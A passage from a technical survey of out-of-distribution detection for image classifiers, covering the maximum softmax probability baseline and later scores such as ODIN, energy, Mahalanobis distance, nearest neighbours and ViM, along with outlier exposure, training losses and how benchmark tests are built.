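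Two details of the set-up affect the numbers. The speech recogniser outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence at most time steps, so Hendrycks and Gimpel left that symbol out when they computed the softmax. They also describe the ID side of the image tests inconsistently, once as the correctly classified test images and once as all of them. The random values suggest the former, since ID images make up 33% of the CIFAR-10 test against SUN but only 27% of the CIFAR-100 test, although both datasets have 10,000 test images. Leaving out the errors raises AUROC, because misclassified images tend to have a low MSP. If the misclassified CIFAR-100 images were indistinguishable from SUN scenes, including them would lower the AUROC from 91% to about 83%.

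### Calibrated confidence and useful ranking

The MNIST classifier gave Gaussian noise an average MSP of 91%, which can't be the probability that its predictions were right, because the noise contains no digit. But the classifier was even more confident about most real digits, so the AUROC on the same noise was 90%, meaning that a random digit had a higher MSP than a random noise image nine times out of ten. Hendrycks and Gimpel's main observation was that softmax probabilities can be misleading as a measure of confidence and still rank inputs usefully.

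A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the inputs with an MSP of 80%. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model whose MSP is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. This model is badly calibrated, but its MSP separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 100%. Conversely, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its MSP has an AUROC of 50%.

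MSP can't be calibrated on inputs from a new class. Every answer is wrong, so the calibrated confidence would be zero, but the largest of K probabilities that add up to one is at least 1/K. MSP can still rank these inputs perfectly, with all of them below the in-distribution inputs. But a rule such as "accept anything above 90%" treats MSP as a calibrated probability and would accept much of the noise.

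Plaut and colleagues found the same split between calibration and ranking in 14 chat language models answering multiple-choice questions. Most were overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated (a correlation of −0.21 between accuracy and calibration error). But the AUROC of MSP for telling right answers from wrong ones rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), from 52% in the weakest model to 86% in the strongest, GPT-4 Turbo. The models are now old, and because the study tested error detection, it provides little evidence about how MSP handles unfamiliar inputs.

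### Why training tends to produce the ranking

Training rewards a classifier for giving a high probability to the correct class of each training example. It doesn't penalise high confidence on other inputs, so the lower MSP on OOD inputs is a by-product that needs explaining.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explain it with the geometry of the last layer. Leaving out the offset b_k, the logit of class k is

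w_k · h = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_k

where ‖h‖ is the length of the feature vector and θ_k is the angle between it and the weights of class k. A long feature vector means that the network has found strong signs of the patterns it learned to look for. A small angle means that these patterns occur in a combination typical of class k. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of the patterns, or an odd mixture of them, so its features tend to be shorter and to point less clearly towards any class. Pearce and colleagues observed both effects in trained networks.

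They then simplify. If all weight vectors have length 1 and spread out evenly, and the features lean towards only one of the K classes, with cosine c, then

MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖h‖ · (c + 1/(K − 1))))

With ten classes, a feature vector of length 8 and a cosine of 0.9 give an MSP of 0.997. Halving the length lowers the MSP to 0.86, and also reducing the cosine to 0.5 lowers it to 0.56.

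The even spread of the weight vectors matters. Pearce and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights in various arrangements, trained the rest of the network on three MNIST digit classes, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Test accuracy was about 99.5% in every arrangement, but AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or free to train. Ordinary training produces a roughly even spread.

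*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across eight datasets, predictions moved closer to a constant guess as the shift grew. This is the best guess for a network that can't see the input, and it equals the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it gives each class 10%, the lowest MSP possible. In the paper's experiments, the features of training images lay mostly in the few directions that the next layer's weights amplify. The features of shifted images lay less in those directions, so the signal weakened from layer to layer and the network's constant offsets, which came close to the constant guess, increasingly determined the output.

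This explanation depends on the training data. If 90% of the training examples belonged to one class, the best guess made without seeing the input would have an MSP of 0.9, and outputs that drifted towards it would not look uncertain. Kang and colleagues studied covariate shifts, such as noise, rotation and sketches, so their measurements don't directly cover new classes. Their explanation is also relevant to the effect of the seed. In the linear model described earlier, weights in directions absent from the training data keep their random starting values. If training instead leaves a deep network with little weight in those directions, unfamiliar inputs will produce weak outputs whatever the seed.

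### When the ranking fails

Pearce and colleagues list several ways in which MSP can fail. An OOD input's features may be further from the boundary between classes than those of the training images, which gives it a higher MSP. If training classes overlap, some ID inputs rightly get a low MSP. Many MSPs may also round to exactly 1, so those inputs cannot be ranked against each other. Finally, if an ID and an OOD input have the same features, no score computed from those features can tell them apart.

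To see which failures matter most, they trained a standard image network on each of five small datasets and used the other four as OOD data. MSP had an average AUROC of 87.7%. The entropy of all the softmax probabilities did slightly better, at 88.4%, and a density model fitted to the features reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gap between entropy and the density model to overconfident extrapolation and overlapping classes, and the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to shared features. The 7.4-point estimate may be too high, since the density model may not have used all the useful information in the features.

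An attacker can even reverse the ranking. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested MSP on images with tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. Its AUROC for separating clean from attacked images was 37%, so the attacked images usually had a higher MSP than the clean ones.

### A first attempt to beat the baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel also proposed a more elaborate detector, the abnormality module. They added a decoder to the classifier and trained it to reconstruct the input from the network's internal activations. They then froze the classifier and decoder, and trained a small scorer that uses reconstruction quality to distinguish clean training examples from artificially distorted ones.

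On MNIST, the module raised the average AUROC over five OOD sets from 93% to 100%. On speech, with a different network from the one in the table, it raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97% and AUPR-Out from 80% to 98%. The background noise in the speech test hardly affected the classifier, whose error rate was 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech, so MSP gave only a weak signal, but the module could still detect the change in the input.

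The comparison favours the module, however, because it was trained on examples of abnormal inputs and MSP was not. The speech module was trained on white, pink and brown noise and tested on other noises, such as those of airports and restaurants. Its lowest AUROC, 90%, was on Chinese speech, the only shift in that test that didn't consist of added noise. That is still 11 points better than MSP, but the lower score suggests that the near-perfect results partly reflect how similar the test distortions were to those in training.

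### Better than chance, but on one training run

Hendrycks and Gimpel report that all their AUROCs differ from chance with high significance by the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. This test counts correctly ordered pairs, as AUROC does, so it checks whether the AUROC differs from 50%. With large samples, even a detector barely better than chance can pass. For 10,000 independent inputs of each kind, the standard error under chance is about 0.4 points, so an AUROC of 51% would be significant at the 5% level.

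The test also treats the trained network as fixed. The paper reports one figure per test and no repeated runs, seeds or spread between runs. The closest it comes to a repeat is the second MNIST classifier, which had the same width and depth but was trained together with the decoder. From the first network to the second, MSP's AUROC went from 85% to 87% on notMNIST, from 95% to 98% on grey CIFAR-10 images, and from 90% to 88% on Gaussian noise. Sampling error on notMNIST is only about 0.3 points, so the networks probably differ. But the decoder may have caused the difference, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the seed.

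Pearce and colleagues repeated their training five times per dataset. For CIFAR-10, MSP had a mean AUROC of 85.4% with a standard error of 1.1 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between runs. The standard error of the classifier's accuracy was only 0.1 points. If a new score beats MSP's AUROC by one point on a single network, the difference could therefore be due to variation between training runs.

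### MSP in 2025 and 2026

MSP is still the standard baseline, and it sometimes outperforms other methods. Li and colleagues called it highly competitive in 2025, even though they consider classifier uncertainty the wrong quantity for the task. But the results on ImageNet are poor in absolute terms. With MSP and similar scores, over 60% of OOD images were wrongly accepted on average across 14 classifiers when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images.

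Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They searched ImageNet's validation set for mislabelled pictures and found 655 that show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then tried MSP and 20 other detectors on eight classifiers. Scores based on distances between features beat MSP and the other detectors on six of the eight, but every combination of detector and classifier accepted most of the 655 images as ID.

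The order was reversed on medical images in *MARVEL* (2026), where MSP had the highest AUROC on three datasets, between 85% and 92%, and distance-based scores were roughly 15 to 20 points lower. All the detectors ran on networks trained with that paper's own method, so the order may not hold for ordinary networks. *CORE* (2026) found logit-based scores, including MSP, the most consistent across architectures, but notes that they miss any OOD input with confident logits.

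The evidence for MSP is stronger in error detection. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found a simple softmax score the best overall in a large comparison. Kalita and Singh later compared MSP with a score that checks whether a prediction survives small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. With three seeds per configuration, MSP was better on clean images in every model family, and the other score needed 8 to 15 times as much computation on standard convolutional networks. *VOLTA* (2026) notes that many detectors that beat MSP on OOD inputs are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

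MSP's performance also depends on how the network was trained. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture and training images but different training methods, and found that no detector was best throughout. Among the less accurate networks, MSP improved steeply with accuracy. Some methods that raise accuracy further, such as blending training images together, increased the overlap between ID and OOD scores. These results support Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 recommendation that anyone proposing a new detector should compute MSP on their own classifiers, across several tasks and architectures, instead of comparing with the numbers in the original paper.

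## Later scores and how each is computed

MSP scores an image using only the network's largest softmax probability. Most later scores use information that MSP discards, either from the logits or from the features used to compute them. As before, a higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD.

### ODIN's temperature and input perturbation

Softmax hides differences between large leads. In a three-class network, logits of (10, 0, 0) give an MSP of 0.9999 and logits of (20, 0, 0) give one that rounds to 1.0000, although the lead is twice as large. ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues introduced, divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

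p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T = 10, the two inputs get maximum probabilities of 0.58 and 0.79, which are easy to tell apart. At very high temperatures, the ranking depends only on the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. Temperature alone doesn't change the ranking in a two-class network, because the MSP increases with the gap between the two logits at every T.

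ODIN also alters the image. It computes how log p_max, the logarithm of the highest probability, responds to each pixel, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_max(x; T))

The score is 1 − p_max(x̃; T). For small ε, the shift raises log p_max by about ε times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients, so images with steep gradients gain the most. Liang and colleagues observe that the gain can be larger for ID images than for OOD images, which moves the scores of the two groups further apart. The method also needs a backward pass and a second forward pass for every image.

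For a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, the two steps together cut the share of cropped TinyImageNet images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. ODIN estimates nothing from the training images, but it requires choosing T and ε. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD test set, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the pair with which the detector accepted the fewest of those images.

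A deployed detector has no such sample of the inputs it will meet. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of OOD images for tuning seems unimportant. But in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) observe that most such work tunes its settings on a type of anomaly that also appears in the test, which makes the test more lenient.

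### Maximum logit and energy

At any temperature, softmax keeps only the differences between logits. Take two inputs with logits (10, 8, 1) and (4, 2, −5). Subtracting 6 from each logit of the first input gives those of the second, so both have an MSP of 0.88. The simplest score that separates them is the *maximum logit*, with its sign reversed:

s(x) = −max_k z_k

This gives −10 and −4, so the second input looks more like OOD. The *energy* score uses all the logits:

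E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax. Its logarithm, the log-sum-exp, is 10.13 for the first input and 4.13 for the second, so the energies are −10.13 and −4.13. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how this relates to MSP:

log MSP = max_k z_k + E(x)

The log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the maximum logit plus the energy. The maximum logit tends to be higher for familiar inputs while the energy tends to be lower, so part of the signal cancels out. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number had MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99, but log-sum-exp values (negative energies) of 11.19 and 7.11.

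The size of the logits can indicate how strongly an image matches the patterns the network learned. A logit grows with the length of the feature vector h, and Pearce and colleagues observed that unfamiliar images often have shorter feature vectors. But two inputs that differ by a constant in every logit, like the pair above, may be rare in practice. The mean logit is w̄ · h + b̄, where w̄ and b̄ are the class weights and offsets averaged over classes. In plain gradient descent on the usual classification loss, the updates to the class weights sum to zero, so w̄ doesn't change. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it. The mean logit then ends up nearly equal for all inputs, and energy improves on MSP mainly because it doesn't saturate, an explanation that fits the real pair of images.

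Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. They argue that training lowers the energy of the training images. A gradient step raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is its probability, and lowers each other logit in proportion to that class's probability. If the step acted on the logits directly, log-sum-exp would change in proportion to p_y − Σ_j p_j². This is never negative once the correct class is the most probable, so the argument holds for most training images. But lowering their energy doesn't determine the energy of any other input. The loss also stays the same if all the logits of an image shift by the same amount, but that shift would change the supposed density. Energy is therefore better regarded as a useful measure of the network's response than as an estimate of density.

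Large logits can also mislead. If two inputs have the same maximum logit, the one with the lower MSP gets the lower energy, and so looks more familiar. Logits of (10, 10, 10) have an energy of −11.10 and logits of (10, 0, 0) an energy of −10.00, so an odd mixture of three classes would look more normal than a clear example of one. An unfamiliar image may activate a few features strongly enough to produce large logits. Training may also shrink the useful differences in logit size. Krumpl and colleagues found that heavy regularisation, such as blending training images, narrows the range of maximum logits.

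Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 network cut the average share of OOD images accepted from 51% to 33%, at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On Textures, the accepted share fell from 59% to 53%, but AUROC also fell, from 88.5% to 85.2%, so energy ranked fewer pairs of in-distribution and OOD images correctly.

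Hendrycks and colleagues used the maximum logit for a different reason. In a network with hundreds of classes, many classes look alike, and softmax divides the probability between them. Suppose a dog could be either of two similar breeds and gets logits of (12, 12, 0). Its MSP is 0.50, so it looks more like OOD than the input with logits (4, 2, −5). The maximum logit reverses that order. Consistent with this, switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised average AUROC only from 90.1% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10, but from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, which has 365 scene categories. In some tests AUROC fell, for example from 89% to 79% on ImageNet with noise images in which every pixel took one of two extreme values.

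The log-sum-exp of the logits exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, where K is the number of classes (6.9 for 1,000 classes), and the two are nearly equal when one logit is much larger than the rest. Neither score requires fitting anything to data after the network is trained.

### Mahalanobis distance

A logit measures the features only along one class's weights. A feature vector can therefore lie far from those of all training images and still produce ordinary logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed measuring the distance directly. They pass the training images through the network, compute the mean feature vector μ_k of each class, and compute one covariance matrix C that describes how features vary around their class means. The score of a new image with features h is

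s(x) = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

The inverse of C divides each squared departure by the features' variance in that direction. If features vary with variance 4 along one axis and 0.01 along another, a departure of 2 on the first axis adds 4/4 = 1 to the score, while a departure of 0.5 on the second axis adds 0.25/0.01 = 25.

With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the distance alone detected 54.5% of SVHN images at the 95% threshold, compared with 32.5% for MSP. Lee and colleagues then perturbed the pixels as in ODIN, but to reduce the distance, and combined distances from several layers, with weights from a logistic regression on validation samples. These additions raised detection to 96.4%. They report that tuning with ID samples alone preserved the performance.

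The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such distributions lead to softmax class probabilities, but many other feature distributions are also compatible with a softmax classifier. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the features of each class, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption.

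*Relative Mahalanobis distance* repairs a weakness on near-OOD data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, split the distance into separate contributions from each direction of variation. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the two groups differed in the 120 directions with the most variance and were alike in the rest. Yet the remaining directions made up much of the total and drowned out the difference. The fix is to fit one more Gaussian to all training features, ignoring their classes, and subtract the distance to it:

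s(x) = min_k [MD_k(x) − MD_0(x)]

where MD_k is the distance to class k and MD_0 the distance to the overall Gaussian. In a direction that carries no information about class, the two Gaussians nearly agree and their contributions cancel. AUROC rose from 75% to 81%. In a simulation where only one direction was informative, it rose from 83% to 100%.

The original distance was also unstable within a single training run. On a network that classifies DNA sequences, its AUROC fell from 66% at step 50,000 to 53% at step 500,000, while test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative version's AUROC rose and levelled off along with accuracy. But in large pretrained networks that had been fine-tuned, the original distance often did about as well as the relative version, perhaps because fine-tuning had removed the uninformative features.

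*Mahalanobis++* addresses a different problem, the length of the feature vectors. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, point out that high-dimensional Gaussian vectors of one class should all have nearly the same length. In many networks, the lengths instead varied widely within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors then got small distances whether they were ID or OOD. Black or single-colour images often produce weak activations, so the detector could accept images that nobody would mistake for ordinary photographs. The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length,

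ĥ = h / ‖h‖

and then compute the means, covariance and distances as before.

Müller and Hein tested this normalisation on 44 ImageNet classifiers. The average share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and the score improved on all but three networks, two of which already had well-behaved feature lengths. On one transformer, SwinV2, the original distance accepted more than a tenth of the images in 10 of 17 noise tests, while the normalised version accepted at most a tenth in all 17. But normalisation discards feature length, which gives the energy score much of its signal. It should help when length varies for reasons unrelated to whether an image is familiar, and can worsen detection when unfamiliar images reliably have shorter features.

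### Nearest neighbours

The *k-nearest-neighbour* score avoids fitting a distribution altogether. Sun and colleagues store the normalised features of the training images and find the k-th closest one to the new image:

s(x) = ‖ĥ − ĥ_(k)‖

With k = 1, a single odd training image nearby can make a strange input look familiar. A larger k makes the score less dependent on single images but blurs small clusters. Sun and colleagues used a validation procedure to choose k from ten values between 1 and 5,000, selecting 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. They found that distances between an ordinary classifier's features worked poorly without further steps, and they attribute good results mainly to normalisation and compact classes.

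The method can follow clusters of any shape, but it has to keep the reference set. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that the method never reduces the training set to a fixed-size summary, which makes it harder to maintain as the data change.

### ViM: a virtual class for leftover features

Logits don't include the part of the features that the last layer discards, and a distance to the training data doesn't measure the classifier's confidence. *ViM* (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two kinds of information. It first shifts the features to remove the offsets b_k from the logits. It then finds the *principal subspace*, the set of directions in which the training features are largest. The part of a new feature vector outside this subspace is its residual r. *In or Out?* (2023)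 uses a 1,000-dimensional subspace when the features have 2,048 or more dimensions.

ViM turns the length of the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class:

z_0 = α · ‖r‖

The constant α is the average maximum logit on ID data divided by the average residual length, so z_0 is on the same scale as the real logits. The score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

s(x) = exp(z_0) / (exp(z_0) + Σ_k exp(z_k))

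If both inputs in the earlier example have z_0 = 5, the one with logits (10, 8, 1) scores 0.006 and the one with (4, 2, −5) scores 0.71. ViM's ranking depends only on z_0 + E(x), the energy plus a penalty for unusual features. The penalty can help when OOD images fall outside the principal subspace, but not when their features combine the same directions as those of the training images in new ways.

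### Clipping, pruning and scaling activations

An unfamiliar image can set off a few units so strongly that its logits look normal. *ReAct* (2021) caps each feature at a level c before computing the logits:

h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

Suppose a class gives three features a weight of 1 each, an ID image has features (2, 2, 1) and an OOD image has (1, 1, 6). Their logits are 5 and 8, so the OOD image seems more familiar. Clipping each feature at c = 2 changes the logits to 5 and 4, so the ID image now scores higher. The paper sets c to a percentile of the activations on ID data, such as the 90th, and then applies a logit score such as energy. Setting c too low cuts informative ID activations, while clipping has almost no effect if c is too high.

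ASH and SCALE, which Krumpl and colleagues group with ReAct, use the pattern of each image's activations. ASH sets the smallest activations to zero. One version then multiplies the rest by exp(Q/Q_top), where Q is the sum of all activations before pruning and Q_top is the sum of those that remain. SCALE multiplies every activation by the same kind of factor, without pruning any.

The factor is larger when the activity is spread over many units. For example, the activations (2.2, 2.1, 1.9, 1.8) and (6, 1.5, 0.4, 0.1) both add up to 8. If Q_top is the sum of the two largest activations, the factor is 6.4 for the first set and 2.9 for the second. Larger activations mean larger logits and lower energy, so the method assumes that familiar images activate the units more evenly.

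That assumption can fail badly. In Müller and Hein's tests, the scaled version of ASH accepted an average of 90.7% of OOD images across the 44 networks. Many of those networks have features that can be negative, so the ratio of sums has no clear meaning. Negative features explain only part of the failure, since ASH also accepted about 80% of OOD images on three ResNets, whose features can't be negative.

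### GradNorm, GRAM and RankFeat

*GradNorm* measures how strongly the network's weights would change if training pushed its output towards equal probabilities for all classes. For the last layer, with the usual sum of absolute gradients, the calculation reduces to

s(x) = −(Σ_i |h_i|) · (Σ_k |p_k − 1/K|)

GradNorm multiplies the size of the features by the distance of the output from a uniform distribution. Although it is derived from gradients, it therefore combines a signal similar to the energy score with one similar to MSP. A large value of one factor can compensate for a small value of the other.

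*GRAM* uses activations from layers throughout the network. It multiplies the activations of each pair of channels in a layer to measure which patterns occur together. For each class, it records the smallest and largest of these values in training. The score adds up how far a new image's values fall outside these ranges. It can catch unusual textures that the last layer has discarded. But each limit comes from one extreme training image, so a few odd images can widen the ranges.

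*RankFeat* arranges one image's activations in a matrix, with a row for each channel and a column for each position. It removes the component with the largest singular value and computes the energy from what is left. The idea is that this component tends to be overly strong in OOD images and inflates their logits. Removing it does harm when it carries the evidence for a familiar class.

### Two scores from 2026

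Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask how much more diverse a class's training features would become if the new image joined them. Their measure of diversity equals 1 when all the normalised features point the same way and rises as they spread out. To save time and memory, they keep only the main direction u_c of each class and its eigenvalue λ_c, which is the average of (u_c · ĥ)² over that class's training images. For a large class of N_c images, the increase in log diversity, multiplied by N_c, is then approximately

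N_c Δ_c ≈ 2 · (1 − (u_c · ĥ)² / λ_c)

An image as well aligned with u_c as the average training image contributes zero, and a less aligned one contributes a positive amount. The score sums these contributions over the classes with the highest predicted probability, giving more probable classes more weight. It can also subtract a similar term for the whole training set, for the same reason as relative Mahalanobis distance. Pasarkar and Dieng report that the score performs as well with 1% of the training data. This is good evidence that the score depends little on which training images one uses, but it doesn't show how much the score changes when the network is retrained.

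The bounding-box score of Yahiaoui and colleagues lies between a Gaussian summary and a full reference set. They divide each class's training images into clusters and record the minimum and maximum of many internal measurements in each cluster, which form its box. The measurements include the features before the logits and, for each convolutional channel, the fraction of positions where it is active. The score is the number of a test image's measurements that fall outside the best-fitting box of the predicted class, so an image that fits inside one of these boxes scores 0. As with GRAM, a single training image sets each limit, and they suggest leaving out misclassified or low-confidence images when building the boxes.

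### How much each score takes from the training data

The table gives the approximate number of values that some of these scores store for a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, trained on ImageNet.

| Score | What it estimates or stores | Values |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy, GradNorm, RankFeat | nothing | 0 |
| ReAct | one clipping level | 1 |
| ViM | principal subspace and α | 2 million |
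| Vendi Novelty Score | one direction and eigenvalue per class | 2 million |
| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | class means and one covariance matrix | 4 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus an overall mean and covariance | 6 million |
| k-nearest neighbours | features of all training images | 2.5 billion |

ODIN, ASH and SCALE also estimate nothing from the training set, but they have settings to tune.

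For a fixed network, some of these estimates are precise. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, so each coordinate of a class mean has a standard error of about 3% of the spread within the class. Errors in the covariance matrix matter more, especially in the directions with the least variance, because its inverse gives those directions the most weight. Retraining the network changes the features, so every mean, matrix and stored vector has to be computed again. Fang and colleagues found that RankFeat, which needs no such estimates, still varies widely between seeds.

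### Training with outliers

A post-hoc score depends on whatever separation ordinary training happens to produce. *Outlier exposure* creates more by showing the network unlabelled outlier images during training. Salehi and colleagues describe it as forcing a uniform softmax output on the outliers. The loss is

L = average of −log p_y(x) over ID images + λ · average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x) over outliers

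The first term is the usual classification loss, known as cross-entropy. The second is lowest when every class gets a probability of 1/K, which is also the lowest possible MSP. Liu and colleagues replace the second term with penalties on energy:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The energy penalties apply to ID images with energy above m_in and outliers with energy below m_out. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network for ten epochs (passes through the training images) with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images. Across six test sets, MSP accepted an average of 51% of OOD images before fine-tuning and 8.5% after outlier exposure. The energy score accepted 3.3% after fine-tuning with the energy penalties.

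The main objection is that the outliers may resemble the test images. A broad web collection is likely to contain scenes and textures much like those in Places365 and Textures, two of the six test sets. Liu and colleagues removed images that appear in CIFAR, but this only keeps the network from learning to reject ID images. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in part by citing evidence that outlier exposure generalises to classes of anomaly absent from the outliers. But new classes of web photographs still come from the same broad source as the outliers, so a better test would use a kind of image that the outliers don't cover, such as medical scans. The abnormality module of Hendrycks and Gimpel gives some reason for caution, since it did best on noises similar to those it was trained on.

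### Contrastive training and other loss functions

Contrastive training changes the features without using outliers. Its supervised form pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. This suits distance scores, which work best when classes form tight groups. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29.2% of OOD images with an ordinary network and 11.1% with a contrastive one. But the contrastive network was trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

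Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared four losses on one architecture, ResNet-18. They trained five networks for each loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The losses work as follows:

- *Cross-entropy* is −log p_y, the standard classification loss.
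- *Prototype loss* learns a centre for each class and computes the class probabilities from squared distances to the centres. A further term pulls images towards their own centre.
- *Triplet loss* takes an image a, another image p of the same class and an image n of a different class. It equals max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + 1), where the letters stand for feature vectors, so it vanishes once n is sufficiently further from a than p is.
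- *Average precision (AP) loss* ranks images by their score for each class and equals one minus the average precision of that ranking, summed over classes.

The table gives means and standard deviations over the five runs, in percentages.

| ID data | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95 ± 0.25 | 88.23 ± 0.42 | 90.98 ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06 ± 0.14 | 87.87 ± 0.37 | 91.28 ± 0.51 |
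| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56 ± 0.18 | 88.85 ± 0.20 | 92.25 ± 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | AP | 94.93 ± 0.20 | 88.80 ± 0.19 | 92.34 ± 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10 ± 0.28 | 80.94 ± 0.24 | 80.46 ± 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18 ± 0.54 | 79.95 ± 0.33 | 79.85 ± 1.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00 ± 0.30 | 76.95 ± 0.27 | 80.50 ± 1.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | AP | 77.21 ± 0.46 | 79.32 ± 0.27 | 77.68 ± 1.15 |
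| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66 ± 0.22 | 83.54 ± 0.19 | 91.16 ± 0.25 |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07 ± 0.34 | 80.78 ± 0.17 | 89.73 ± 0.23 |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.12 ± 0.22 | 74.44 ± 0.14 | 84.70 ± 0.23 |
| ImageNet-200 | AP | 86.71 ± 0.30 | 82.47 ± 0.20 | 90.54 ± 0.28 |

Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most consistent choice overall. The evidence for this is firm on near-OOD data with ImageNet-200, where cross-entropy leads AP loss by 1.1 points, about five times the standard deviation between runs. On far-OOD data with CIFAR-100, cross-entropy, prototype and triplet loss are within 0.7 points of one another, with standard deviations of 0.75 to 1.42, so five runs aren't enough to rank them.

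The design also can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the score, as Genç and colleagues acknowledge. The triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image, the AP networks used the entropy of the softmax probabilities, and the other two used entropy or MSP. The study doesn't test a cross-entropy network with a nearest-neighbour score, which might do better or worse. For the CIFAR networks, Genç and colleagues chose between entropy and MSP using TinyImageNet images, and the near-OOD test includes other images from the same dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues criticised this leniency, though choosing between two such similar scores probably improved the results little.

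## Holding out classes, datasets or domains to make a test

Every AUROC depends on which images the researchers chose to call OOD. They get these images by keeping a whole dataset, some of the classes or a domain out of training. The same image can be OOD in one test and ID in another.

### CIFAR-10 in four tests

In the most common design, a network trains on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the OOD images come from other datasets, such as SVHN or TinyImageNet. One trained network can be used for many tests because the training set stays standard, but the classes and the source of the images change together. The datasets may also overlap. For OpenOOD, Yang, Wang and colleagues removed 1,207 TinyImageNet images because they belong to CIFAR-10 classes, and another 1,305 from the scene collection Places365.

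Open-set simulation holds out some of a dataset's classes, such as four of the ten in CIFAR-10. All the images come from the same source, so a detector can't succeed by reacting to a different camera. But the training set is smaller and non-standard, and the result depends on which classes are held out, so researchers average over several splits.

A held-out domain keeps the classes and changes how the images look or where they come from. CIFAR-10-C, for example, contains CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as blur and noise. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) gathered 10,000 ImageNet images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into a set called ImageNet-10.

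They use both sets in a mixed test. The detector should accept CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-10, and reject new classes from CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and several other datasets. Since ImageNet-10 and TinyImageNet both come from ImageNet, the detector can't pass just by recognising the source.

The table follows a dog photograph from the CIFAR-10 test set, and a blurred copy of it, through the four designs.

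| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Dog photograph | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another dataset as OOD | classes and source | the standard training set | ID | not used |
| Held-out classes, including dogs | classes | source | OOD | not used |
| Held-out domain | source or image quality | classes | ID | OOD |
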